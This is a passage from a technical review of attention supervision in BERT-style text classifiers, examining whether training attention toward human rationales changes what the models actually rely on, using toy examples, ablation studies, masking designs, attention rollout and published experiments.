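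In BERT, the feed-forward steps with relatively large effects were in the third layer and the ninth to eleventh layers. Eilertsen and colleagues' supervised head is in the ninth layer by this count, so one of these steps comes directly after it. These steps often strengthened links between pieces of a word or between words in a set phrase. This gives no particular reason to expect them to amplify punctuation. The surrounding residual connections and rescaling steps weakened their effects. Fine-tuning could teach a feed-forward step to amplify a cue, but these measurements of pretrained models don't show that it does.

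### Removing heads

A model may not use every path available to it. One way to check is to remove part of the model and see whether its predictions change. In the running example, removing the supervised head from layer 2 distinguishes the two ways the "!" can reach the classifier. If the cue is already in [CLS], its vector without the head's output is (0, 0.5), and the score stays at 1. If the cue arrives through the vector at "great", as in the mixing example, [CLS] stays at (0, 0), and the score falls to 0.

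Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task like the one Stacey and colleagues used. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with zeros and found that removing most heads changed accuracy little. They also removed single heads from the part of a translation model that reads the source text. Only 8 of the 96 removals had a statistically significant effect, and half of those improved the translations.

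They then kept only the best head in one layer at a time. In BERT's last layer, this lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. The largest loss in any layer was 0.96 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant at the 1% level. Evidently the other eleven heads in the last layer add very little to the accuracy of the rest of the model, as one would expect if the [CLS] vector entering that layer already contained most of the evidence for the label. But the remaining head may have supplied something essential, so removing all twelve would test the residual path more directly.

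Other results show that models depend heavily on some attention heads and cannot always compensate when heads are removed after training. Michel and colleagues removed heads from across BERT, starting with those they estimated to be least important. They could remove up to 40% without a noticeable drop in accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy fell sharply. In the translation model, leaving only one head in the last layer that links the translation to the source text lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 13.6 points from about 36.

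Michel and colleagues removed heads from finished models, which had no chance to adjust, whereas an attention loss acts throughout fine-tuning. A model could lose much of its accuracy when a head is removed abruptly and still learn to do without that head over thousands of training steps. The 2021 study by Kobayashi and colleagues cites work by Voita and colleagues, who continued training the model while removing heads and also found that many were dispensable.

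Heads also become unequal in importance during training. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that most heads were about equally important during the first two passes over the data. By the tenth pass, many were unimportant, and removing up to 40% of all heads preserved 85% to 90% of the model's score. Supervision might therefore make a head important if it started early enough. But attention supervision usually begins after BERT's long pretraining, when many of its heads' roles may already be fixed.

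*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), gives reasons for caution about all such experiments. Setting a head's output to zero can create vectors that the model never encounters in normal use, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect the artificial input to later layers. Replacing the output with its average over a data set reduces this problem. Removal also tests whether a head is necessary, not whether it is enough to produce the prediction. (The review credits Michel and colleagues with finding that 70% to 90% of BERT's heads are removable, but their own figure is up to 40%.)

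The review also describes backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing. They can make a head look unimportant when it is removed, even though the intact model depends on it, so removing heads is a flawed test of how a model normally works. Backup heads are also a concern for attention supervision, because one could take over when supervision redirects a head that used to carry information about "!".

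### Blocking a token

Removing a whole head shows whether its output matters, but not which token's information the model took from it. Blocking one token's information is more specific. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal test comes close to this by setting a token's value vectors to zero in every layer, so the token can no longer pass its content to other positions. They found that models depend heavily on what some tokens pass on through attention, and that raw weights are a poor way to find those tokens.

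In a classifier with supervised attention, a researcher could test which path "!" takes by setting its value vector to zero in one head at a time. In the residual-path example, doing this in layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while doing it in the supervised head changes nothing. That pattern would identify the unsupervised head as the path. The test is not quite complete, because "!" still has a key and so still takes attention weight from other tokens. Deleting "!" from the text would remove that influence too, but it would not reveal which path "!" had taken.

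Neither Michel and colleagues nor Cunningham and Muça Cirone supervised attention in their models, but their findings make it reasonable to assume, until someone shows otherwise, that a single supervised head in BERT is dispensable. This is particularly so when researchers choose the head for how well it learns the rationale. However, supervision might make that head more important. Michel and colleagues also found that the effects of removing individual heads had a correlation above 0.5 between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. If researchers tested heads before supervising them, as Wang and colleagues did in their image model, their choice of head should carry over to new kinds of text to some extent.

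Ferreira and colleagues provide some evidence from models trained with a loss on the last layer's average attention. They compared explanations with human rationales layer by layer and found that agreement improved only in the last layer, which is the basis for their concern about computation hidden in lower layers. The unchanged scores in those layers show that the effect of supervision did not spread downward, although the gradient argument had suggested it might, but they do not show that the classifier still uses what those layers bring to [CLS]. Removing the supervised last-layer heads from the same models would help settle that, because a classifier that kept its accuracy without them could not be relying on them much.

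## Training set-ups in which the constraint would hold

In the examples so far, the model could keep using the "!" because the attention loss covered only one step of a longer computation. On a third view, the problem is what researchers supervise, not supervision itself. If every layer blocked information from unmarked words, the strong claim would follow from the weak one. This is provable when the restriction is exact.

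### Restricting every layer

Let $R$ contain [CLS] and the marked tokens, and write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Suppose that in every head of every layer, the positions in $R$ give zero attention weight to positions outside $R$. Then, by induction over the layers, each $x_i^l$ with $i$ in $R$ depends only on the tokens in $R$ and their positions.

- Before the first layer, $x_i^0$ depends only on token $i$ and where it stands in the text.
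- Suppose the statement holds after layer $l$. In the next layer, a head at position $i$ computes its weights from the query at $i$ and the keys in $R$, then averages values from $R$. All of these come from vectors that depend only on $R$, so the output does too. The residual connection adds $x_i^l$, and the feed-forward and rescaling steps use nothing from other positions. The statement therefore holds after layer $l+1$.

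After the last layer, the [CLS] vector that the classifier uses depends only on tokens in $R$. The unmarked positions can hold anything, because no position in $R$ receives information from them. In the running example, neither [CLS] nor "great" can receive information from any "!" in layer 1, so the classifier (0, 2) gives every version of the review a score of 0. The null space also stops mattering, because any alternative weights would still fall on tokens in $R$.

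The scores of excluded tokens have to be set to a very large negative number before the softmax, so that their weights become zero. Zeroing the weights after the softmax is not enough unless the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose "!" is excluded and the head considers only "great" and "!", which have equal scores. Without rescaling, "great" gets a weight of 1/2 when the "!" is present and 1 when it is absent, so its weight still depends on the excluded token.

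A model restricted in this way does the same arithmetic as a model that receives only the tokens in $R$, with their original position numbers. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, use such masking at every layer to withhold parts of an image from a classifier. They also train the model with random parts missing, because a model trained only on complete images may respond oddly to incomplete ones.

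The position numbers still carry a little information. A marked word at position 200 shows that the review is long, and so does the separator token at the end if the mask keeps it.

### Masking before and after the encoder

The encoder is the stack of layers that produces the contextualized representations. Removing tokens before it runs gives the guarantee, but removing their vectors afterwards does not. In the mixing example, layer 1 outputs the vector (1, 0.5) at "great". Even though the mask discards the vector at "!", a classifier that receives only the vector at "great" still gives a score of 1 when the input contains the "!" and 0 when it doesn't.

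*CHARM*, a system for detecting moral language in social media posts, applies its rationales after the encoder. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, train a selector on human rationales and use it to steer how the model averages its final vectors $h_t$:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{rat}}, \qquad u = \sum_t a_t h_t.$$

$a^{\text{base}}$ is the model's ordinary attention distribution, $a^{\text{rat}}$ comes from the selector, and training sets $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. Even with $\alpha = 1$ and a perfect selector, unselected text can reach the classifier. Llama, a decoder model, encodes the text, so the vector at a selected word can contain information from everything before it. Unselected text can also reach the classifier through a dictionary tool, which scores the post on seven kinds of cooperation. The model combines those scores with $u$.

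Rationale supervision improved CHARM's comprehensiveness from 0.04 to 0.25 and its sufficiency from 0.20 to 0.02, so the selected words evidently matter to the prediction. But the versions with and without supervision are each scored on the words they select, so part of the improvement may only reflect a better choice of words.

Some models need a mask on both the input vectors and the final vectors. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes multiplying the token vectors by a mask before the first layer. This was enough for classifiers that use [CLS], but not for one that averages all the final vectors, which still made a definite prediction when the whole text was masked. Masked positions still produce final vectors, and these enter the average unless a second mask removes them.

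### How close an attention loss can come

An attention loss can only approximate the hard mask, and to do so it has to cover the rows of the marked tokens as well as the [CLS] row. For a 50-token text with five marked words, that is 804 of BERT's 7,200 attention distributions. Only one or three were supervised in the BERT studies described earlier.

Supervising [CLS] in every head of every layer still leaves a gap. In the mixing example, let [CLS] give all its weight to "great" in both layers, while "great" takes in half of the "!" in layer 1 as before. [CLS] becomes (1, 0) and then

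$$(1,\ 0) + (1,\ 0.5) = (2,\ 0.5).$$

The classifier (0, 2) gives a score of 1 with the "!" and 0 without it, and every [CLS] weight matches the target.

Muscato and colleagues tried a loss that includes the other rows by comparing the human rationale with the average of all rows in one head. This covers every position, but only in that head of one layer. Each row also has little effect on the average. In a 50-token text, [CLS] could put all its weight on "!" and shift the average by only 0.02.

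Even a loss on all the relevant rows leaves some weight on unmarked tokens, because a softmax never produces an exact zero. Ferreira and colleagues reduce this weight by minimising the classification loss subject to a limit on the explanation loss, set close to the lowest value reachable by training on that loss alone. This removes the concern that a small $\lambda$ makes the supervision too weak, but unmarked tokens still receive some weight.

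### A loss on attention rollout

Attention rollout replaces the separate targets for each layer with a single target for the whole stack. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, mix it equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

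The [CLS] row of the product estimates how much each input token contributes to the final [CLS] vector. Because every step is differentiable, a training loss can be applied to the row. Ferreira and colleagues train text classifiers this way, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) does the same for an image classifier, with human visual attention as the target.

Rollout registers both of the paths that a last-layer loss misses. In the mixing example, suppose that [CLS] and "!" attend to themselves in layer 1. The "!" then gets a rollout weight of

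$$0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125,$$

where 0.25 is its share of the vector at "great" after layer 1 and 0.5 is the share [CLS] takes from that vector. In the residual-path example, [CLS] itself has a share of 0.25 from "!" after layer 1 and keeps half of it, so the result is again 0.125. Raw attention in layer 2 gives the "!" nothing in either case. A loss on rollout would penalize both models.

The formula also shows how leftover weight builds up. Suppose each position in $R$ gives a fraction $\epsilon$ of its weight to unmarked positions in every layer, and those positions contain only unmarked text. The rollout share of unmarked text at [CLS] after $L$ layers is then

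$$1 - (1 - \epsilon/2)^L.$$

With twelve layers, the share is about 6% when $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and about 26% when $\epsilon$ is 0.05. It is smaller if the unmarked positions also take in marked words. But a classifier can read a yes-or-no cue from a very small part of a vector, so its prediction may still depend on even a modest share.

Rollout is also a rough estimate of how much each token contributes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that it leaves out the value and output matrices and the rescaling and feed-forward steps. A model could therefore lower its rollout loss by shifting attention weight away from "!" while lengthening that token's vector to compensate. Averaging the heads can also hide a single head that attends to "!", as it does in a last-layer loss.

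Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout as a diagnostic tool and warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. In a small model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout's last-layer scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, against 0.29 for raw attention. But in a small BERT-like model fine-tuned on film-review sentences, rollout's correlation with gradient scores was only 0.13, barely above raw attention's 0.09. Matching rollout to the rationale would therefore be weak evidence that a model like this one relies on the rationale.

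### Selecting tokens first

A hard mask avoids these approximations, but it requires a choice of which tokens to keep. Annotators choose them for the training texts. New texts have no human rationale, so in a select-then-classify model, a selector network chooses tokens from the full text and a separate predictor network assigns the label from those tokens.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied this design with BERT in both roles. They replaced the vector of each unselected token with that of a blank before the predictor's first layer. They used three data sets: MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct; FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia; and E-SNLI, which adds human rationales to SNLI's sentence pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

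| What the predictor receives | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text (ordinary BERT) | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Human rationale only (same BERT) | 73.9 | 89.4 | 73.9 |
| Tokens chosen by a selector trained on human rationales | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Full text with selected tokens tagged (best models) | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, removing the text that annotators had not marked raised accuracy by almost six points, so that text was evidently misleading the ordinary model. The gain disappeared when a trained selector, rather than the annotators, chose which text to keep. Instead of a hard mask, the best models on all three data sets add one learned vector to selected tokens and another to the rest, which leaves every word visible. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a weak guarantee that the selected words matter. These models also differed in other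 ways, such as selecting whole sentences, so the added vectors may not account for all of their improvement.

More recent selectors lose less accuracy on some tasks. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, set the vectors of unselected tokens to zero before the predictor's first layer, so those tokens cannot reach the predictor directly. On film reviews cut to at most 256 tokens, BERT's accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.2% with about 10% of the tokens selected. A much smaller BERT fell from 87.7% to 86.3%, but reached 89.2% when it also learned from the larger model's selections and predictions. However, the selector learns which words help the predictor rather than which words annotators marked, so it could select the "!" itself. Dai and Goebel regard that as a strength, since the selection would then expose a bias in the training data.

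### When the selection gives away the label

The selector processes the whole text, so its choice of tokens can carry information that the tokens themselves do not. In reviews like "the film was great !", it might keep only "film" when there is a "!" and only "was" when there isn't. A predictor trained alongside it could learn that "film" means positive, and its predicted label would then depend on the "!", which it never receives.

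Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favor codes in which the selector signals the label through its choice of features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features uses at most one feature per input. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, a jointly trained model reached 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. No one could recognize a digit from one pixel, so the selector must have classified the image itself and signaled the answer by which pixel it chose.

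Training the selector on human rationales reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it, because the selector's errors can still form a code. Carton and colleagues' supervised selector made many errors, with an F1 score of only 46.5 out of 100 against the human rationales on MultiRC. Dai and Goebel likewise concede that their design remains vulnerable to covert communication.

Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on randomly chosen subsets of the input before pairing it with the selector, so the two cannot learn a shared code. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) object in *Hide&Seek* that such a predictor has to handle an enormous number of possible subsets. They instead train the two jointly and replace the removed part of each feature with a random value drawn from the data, so that removed features no longer stand out as zeros. They tested this on tables, images and gene data,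 but it looks less promising for text. To detect the replacements, a predictor would have to recognize values that don't fit together, and BERT learns to do that with words in pretraining. Their masks are also fractional, so part of an unselected feature's value can still reach the predictor.

Neither remedy stops a cue from influencing which real evidence the selector picks. If a review contains both "great" and "dull", the selector could pick "great" when there is a "!" and "dull" otherwise. The predictor would then rely on the usual meaning of a sentiment word, but the "!" would still determine the label.

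*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) describes a model that runs BERT on each sentence separately, together with the question or claim, and uses its most confident prediction. No sentence can affect how the model scores another, and there is no separate selector to send a signal. This separation applies only between sentences, so "great" and the "!" that follows it would still be processed together. On MultiRC, a version supervised with human rationales got 69.1% right, compared with 67.7% for ordinary BERT.

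The designs leave different routes open:

| Design | How unmarked text can still affect the label |
|---|---|
| Loss on [CLS] weights in every layer | Through the vectors of marked words |
| Loss on all relevant rows | Through leftover weight |
| Loss on attention rollout | Through leftover weight and longer vectors |
| Rationale-steered averaging after the encoder | Through the vectors of selected words |
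| Select-then-classify, masked before the encoder | Through the choice of tokens |
| Each sentence encoded separately | Within the chosen sentence, and through competition between sentences |

### What a hard constraint discards

Annotators usually mark a small part of the text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, report that rationales cover 19% of the tokens in HateXplain and 21% in E-SNLI, so a hard mask would delete about four fifths of each text. When they cut the test texts in six data sets down to the rationales, the probability of the correct label tended to fall for BERT, which suggests that the unmarked words had been useful, but it tended to rise for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. Part of these changes may reflect how each model handles ungrammatical fragments, but they show that how much the constraint hurts predictions depends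 on the model as well as the annotations.

Leaving out evidence does more harm than including extra words. When Carton and colleagues randomly dropped about 40% of the rationale tokens on MultiRC, the rationales lost their advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of unmarked tokens did much less harm. A cautious designer would therefore keep more text than the annotators marked, at the risk of also keeping tokens such as the "!". Some human rationales are inadequate even with no tokens dropped. For the FEVER claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the annotator left out the sentence that names its actual owner, the Wanda Group.

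A model that processes sentences separately cannot tell whom "she" refers to if the name is in another sentence. The problem is worse for film reviews, which often praise some things before reaching a negative verdict. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model got 85.8% of reviews right with rationale supervision and 60.6% without it, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT.

Some labels are not supported by any particular set of words. Glockner and colleagues tested an ordinary BERT trained on MultiRC after removing all the annotated evidence from the passages. It still recognized 81.8% of the wrong answers as wrong, but only 28.4% of the correct answers as correct. Apparently, the absence of support was enough for it to reject an answer. In their single-sentence model, rationale supervision raised the share of correct rejections that were based on an annotated sentence from 36% to 80%,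 although the task did not require that sentence. Similarly, a social media post is harmless because nothing in it is hateful, and a model can establish that only by using the whole post.

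## Whether other attribution methods register the change

Supporters and critics of attention supervision agree that it changes the supervised weights, but they expect different effects on the rest of the model. If supervision makes a classifier rely more on the words that annotators marked, other attribution methods should also rank those words higher than they would for an ordinary classifier, even if those methods played no part in training. If only the attention weights change, the rankings should stay much the same.

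Studies that use the trained attention weights as the model's explanation, as Muscato and colleagues do, can't show whether other attribution methods register the change. Ferreira and colleagues designed an experiment that could test this.

### Training on one method and checking with others

They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT that accepts longer texts, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 6,920 sentences from SST and ran each set-up with 15 different random seeds. A simple algorithm derived the rationales from sentiment labels that people had given to phrases within each sentence; nobody had marked the rationales directly.

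Three attribution methods served as training signals, each in its own set of models:

- the last layer's attention weights from [CLS], averaged over heads;
- attention rollout;
- input times gradient, the estimate of the prediction's sensitivity to each token that Joshi and colleagues also supervised.

All three training signals require little enough computation to use at every training step. ALTI and DecompX require too much, so Ferreira and colleagues used them only as checks. They ran two versions of DecompX, one that stops at the final [CLS] vector and one that continues through the classification head, which turns this vector into label scores. Each training signal could also serve as a check on models trained with another.

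Ferreira and colleagues mainly measured plausibility by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random marked token above a random unmarked one. A sentence with two marked and three unmarked tokens has six such pairs, and if the marked token ranks higher in five of them, the AUC is about 83 out of 100. A random ranking would have an AUC of about 50, and an AUC below 50 means unmarked tokens tend to rank higher. Some methods give negative scores to tokens that count against the label. Ferreira and colleagues ignored the sign, so a token ranks high if it has a large effect in either direction.

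### Only the supervised weights changed

The table gives average AUC scores on held-out SST sentences. "Constrained" models had to reach a much lower explanation loss, which measures the mismatch between the training signal and the rationale.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
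| Attention supervised | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Attention supervised, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout supervised | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Rollout supervised, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

In the ordinary model, attention ranked marked words below unmarked ones more often than not. Supervision raised its score from 35.6 to 78.6, so the weak claim holds. The score for DecompX with the classification head barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. With 15 runs per set-up, the uncertainty in this difference is about one point, so supervision had at most a small effect on this score.

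The AUC alone could miss some changes. A model that stopped using "!" and started using "the" might keep the same score, since both are unmarked. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also compared the full token rankings of ordinary and supervised models, using the disagreement between separate runs of the ordinary model as a reference. For methods other than attention, the rankings from supervised and ordinary models mostly differed no more than those from separate ordinary runs.

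Agreement with the rationales improved only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss, but the lower layers may have kept working roughly as they did in an ordinary classifier, since the loss did little to penalize this.

Supervised attention still went with somewhat better F1 scores on unfamiliar text:

| Test data | Ordinary | Attention supervised | Attention supervised, constrained | Rollout supervised, constrained |
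|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 92.4 |
| Amazon (films and television) | 83.9 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 81.4 |

Much of the gain on Movies came from fewer bad runs, as the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. Supporters of supervised attention had treated better results on unfamiliar text as a sign that the model relies more on the right words. Here the results improved, but DecompX detected no such shift. The gains mostly disappeared in the constrained models, even though their attention matched the rationales even more closely. These differences are small, however, compared with the variation between runs.

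### Forcing the explanation loss down

The supervision could have been too weak, since minimising a weighted sum of two losses can leave one fairly high if lowering it would raise the other. To check, Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the explanation loss alone, without labels. Attention supervision then reached a loss of 0.030, compared with 0.040 when both losses were used. The gap was much larger for rollout, at 0.032 compared with 0.064, which explains why supervising rollout had barely changed even its own AUC.

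The constrained version removes this freedom. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{class}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the explanation loss and $b$ is a limit close to the lowest value that training on this loss alone can reach. In practice, the fixed factor $\lambda$ becomes a number that training adjusts, increasing it while the loss is above the limit. The researchers also kept only model versions whose loss on held-out data came within 10% of the limit.

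Under this constraint, attention's AUC rose to 87.6, close to the 89.0 of a model trained only on the attention loss. DecompX without the head scored 56.8, slightly below the ordinary model's 57.5. F1 on the SST test set did not drop. A last-layer attention loss can therefore come close to its minimum with almost no harm to classification and no visible gain on DecompX, roughly as expected if the rest of the model could keep computing as it did before.

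Constraining rollout had a very different effect. DecompX rose to 81.3 without the head and 76.9 with it, input times gradient rose from chance level to 67.6, and scores also improved in the lower layers. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient, because a rollout loss directly trains the attention weights of every layer, whereas a last-layer loss affects lower layers only through the vectors they pass upward.

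But the constrained rollout model was a worse classifier. F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the SST test set and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other data sets, although the drop on Movies could be due to chance. Constraining input times gradient also changed the other methods' attributions, though less, and it made training unstable. Only about one run in three reached a low value on both losses, and the average F1 on Movies was 75.8.

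Ferreira and colleagues conclude that stronger reliance on plausible words does not seem to cause the improvements on unfamiliar text. Their results support this fairly well, since the models that improved showed no increase in reliance and the models with more reliance got worse. Saying that reliance on human rationales harms a classifier would go beyond this conclusion.

- A constraint on rollout restricts the attention pattern of the whole stack. Some of the lost accuracy may come from disrupting other uses of attention, such as working out what "not" applies to.
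- The SST rationales are broad. Kamp and colleagues, who derived them by the same method, report that they cover 46% of the tokens, so many marked words may be poor evidence.
- The model has to find the rationale words itself in new texts, and it does this less well on unfamiliar ones. The constrained model's rollout AUC was 89.1 on SST but 69.4 on a set of 50 short Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated, and 62.8 on Movies. Errors in locating the evidence would lower F1 even if the evidence itself were good.

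Carton and colleagues' results on MultiRC also show that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since accuracy rose by almost six points when an ordinary BERT received only the human rationale.

### Which argument the pattern supports

The SST sentences average about 25 tokens, and the longest have about 65. This model's attention heads are the same size as BERT's, so these texts are too short for the null-space theorem to guarantee that alternative attention weights exist. The theorem therefore can't explain the experiment's main result, though the experiment isn't evidence against the theorem.

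The Yelp reviews are longer, averaging 84 tokens. At that length, a head has about 19 directions in which its weights can change without affecting its output. Constrained attention supervision still produced the same pattern, raising attention's AUC from 51.9 to 76.0 while DecompX without the head went from 60.3 to 58.9. Since this pattern also appears in sentences with no guaranteed null space, the null space isn't needed to explain it in the longer reviews.

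The results best fit the argument that evidence can take other paths. As that argument predicts, a loss on the last layer left what [CLS] collects in the eleven layers below largely unchanged, and a loss covering all layers had a broader effect.

Information mixing is also consistent with this result, because DecompX would attribute influence to the "!" whether it reached the classifier through the vector at "great" or by another path, and a rollout loss penalizes both routes. The experiment supports the view that unmarked words still reach the classifier after last-layer supervision, but it does not measure how much of their influence comes through each route.

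### The rise in ALTI

ALTI is the main exception. Its AUC rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with ordinary attention supervision and to 68.3 with the constrained version. The standard deviations are between 2 and 4 points over 15 runs, so the choice of seeds doesn't explain these increases. The increases were smaller on the short Yelp reviews, from 66.2 to 67.4 and 69.4 respectively. Ferreira and colleagues call the effect on ALTI small, but a supporter could fairly point out that it goes in the predicted direction and grows with the strength of supervision.

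One comparison model makes the rise in ALTI less convincing. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on the attention loss alone, and its ALTI score reached 78.2, higher than in any attention-supervised model that also learned to classify. The model never learned to predict labels, so this score cannot reflect which words it used to choose one. DecompX without the head fell to 53.0 in the same model.

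In the two-layer mixing example, the ALTI score for "great" can rise even though the model's prediction doesn't rely on "great" any more than before. Suppose that before supervision, [CLS] attends only to "!" in layer 2 and receives (0, 1). ALTI assigns all the credit to "!". After supervision, [CLS] attends to "great" instead and receives (1, 0.5), and ALTI assigns two thirds of the credit to "great". If the classifier weights are (0, 2), the score for "positive" depends only on "!" in both cases. ALTI measures how much each token contributes to the final vector, but the classifier may not use most of that vector.

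This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because DecompX without the head also describes the final vector and shows almost no change. DecompX is more complete than ALTI because it includes the feed-forward steps, which ALTI omits, but there may still be a small real change in what reaches [CLS].

### What the checks could miss

Some of the flat scores in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Rollout stayed at 27.9 when Ferreira and colleagues supervised attention, but it may be almost unable to register a last-layer change. Its formula guarantees only that each position keeps half of its content at each layer, so after eleven layers the guaranteed share is $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.05%. If heads in the lower layers spread their attention widely, rollout then represents all positions as nearly the same mixture, so it hardly matters which of them [CLS] attends to.

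Input times gradient scored 50.7 in the ordinary model, no better than a random ranking, even though that model classified about 94% of sentences correctly. Either the model relied little on the marked words or the method was bad at finding the words the model used.

DecompX is the stronger check. Ferreira and colleagues tested all their attribution methods by deleting or keeping the top-ranked words, and ALTI and the two versions of DecompX did best, but they ran this test only on the ordinary model. Supervision changes the last layer's attention, so a method that identifies influential words accurately in the ordinary model may be less accurate in the supervised one. DecompX would also miss a cue that works only by changing attention weights.

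In the constrained rollout models, DecompX registered a shift toward the rationale of more than 20 points, so it can detect a shift that occurs across the whole model. It's therefore unlikely that attention supervision caused a shift of similar size that DecompX missed. A narrower change is harder to exclude, because a model could stop using one cue, such as "!", while the average ranking over thousands of other tokens stayed the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that SHAP, another attribution method, did not follow the change in attention either, but it also missed a change that was visible in the model's predictions.

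### One model and one task

All of these results come from one pretrained model and one task, sentiment classification. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this but think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. The reasoning about paths around the last layer applies to any model of this design, but how much a model uses those paths might vary.

Accuracy results suggest some variation between models. Kamp and colleagues supervised last-layer attention in four small transformers on 14 versions of six data sets. On average over three runs, supervision helped BERT on 6 of the 14, ModernBERT on 8, and two text-generating models on 7 and 6. Supervision raised BERT's F1 by 14% at recognizing arguments on topics missing from its training data, but neither text-generating model gained on this task. Kamp and colleagues did not check what the supervised models relied on, so these figures can't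 show whether BERT's larger gain came with a larger change in reliance.

Mathew and colleagues' hate-speech models provide a limited second test using LIME, which played no part in their training. Supervision slightly lowered the overlap between LIME's top words and the human rationales in BERT, and slightly raised it in the recurrent network. A score based on LIME's whole ranking also fell in BERT, from 0.75 to 0.72, and rose in the recurrent network, from 0.65 to 0.69. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the argument about paths, because the recurrent network has fewer paths that bypass its attention weights.

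LIME did register one change in BERT. Deleting the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.50 with supervision and 0.44 without. Supervision may have made predictions depend more on a few words, but those words matched the annotators' choices no better than without it. This is at best weak support for the strong claim, which requires the annotators' words to gain influence.

### Changing the text and blocking attention

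Attribution scores only estimate reliance. A more decisive experiment would make the same change to an ordinary model and a supervised one, then compare the effects on their predictions.

The simplest change to the input is to delete all the unmarked words. If supervision has made the model rely on the rationale, this should affect the supervised model less than the ordinary one, while deleting the marked words should affect it more. Both tests have to use the human rationale so that the two models lose the same words. Swapping words is better than deleting them where possible.

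Changing the text would show whether reliance had changed, but not how a cue still reaches the classifier. To trace the route, researchers could block attention inside the supervised model. One condition would prevent [CLS] from attending to unmarked tokens in every layer below the supervised one, and another would prevent the marked tokens from doing so. The table applies this to the two-layer examples, using the review "great !". The first two models have classifier weights (0, 2). The third is the mixing model with weights (2, 0), so it uses only "great".

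| Change | "!" reaches [CLS] in layer 1 | "!" mixes into "great" | Model that uses only "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete "!" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Block [CLS] from "!" in layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Block "great" from "!" in layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Deletion identifies the model that satisfies the strong claim, and the two blocks distinguish the other models from each other. In a real classifier, both routes may operate together, and each block would then have a partial effect. In a deeper model, information from a cue could also pass through other unmarked tokens, so the blocks have to cover all unmarked tokens, not just the suspected cue.

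Such blocks can damage a model in ways unrelated to the cue, and Kadem and Zheng give a similar warning about removing heads in their review. Applying the same blocks to the ordinary model, and blocking equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens, would give a rough estimate of that damage. Deletion has a similar problem because it leaves ungrammatical fragments. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores when they replaced unmarked words with a mask token or a random vector instead of deleting them.

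Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Ferreira and colleagues ran deletion tests only on the ordinary model. Kamp and colleagues reduced texts to the human rationale, but they also reported the effect only for models without attention supervision. They found that, where supervision helped most, it tended to improve predictions on texts in which the unmarked words had contributed most to the ordinary model's confidence. ModernBERT was an exception. If supervision worked mainly by removing the influence of distracting words, one might have expected the largest gains where those words did the most harm.

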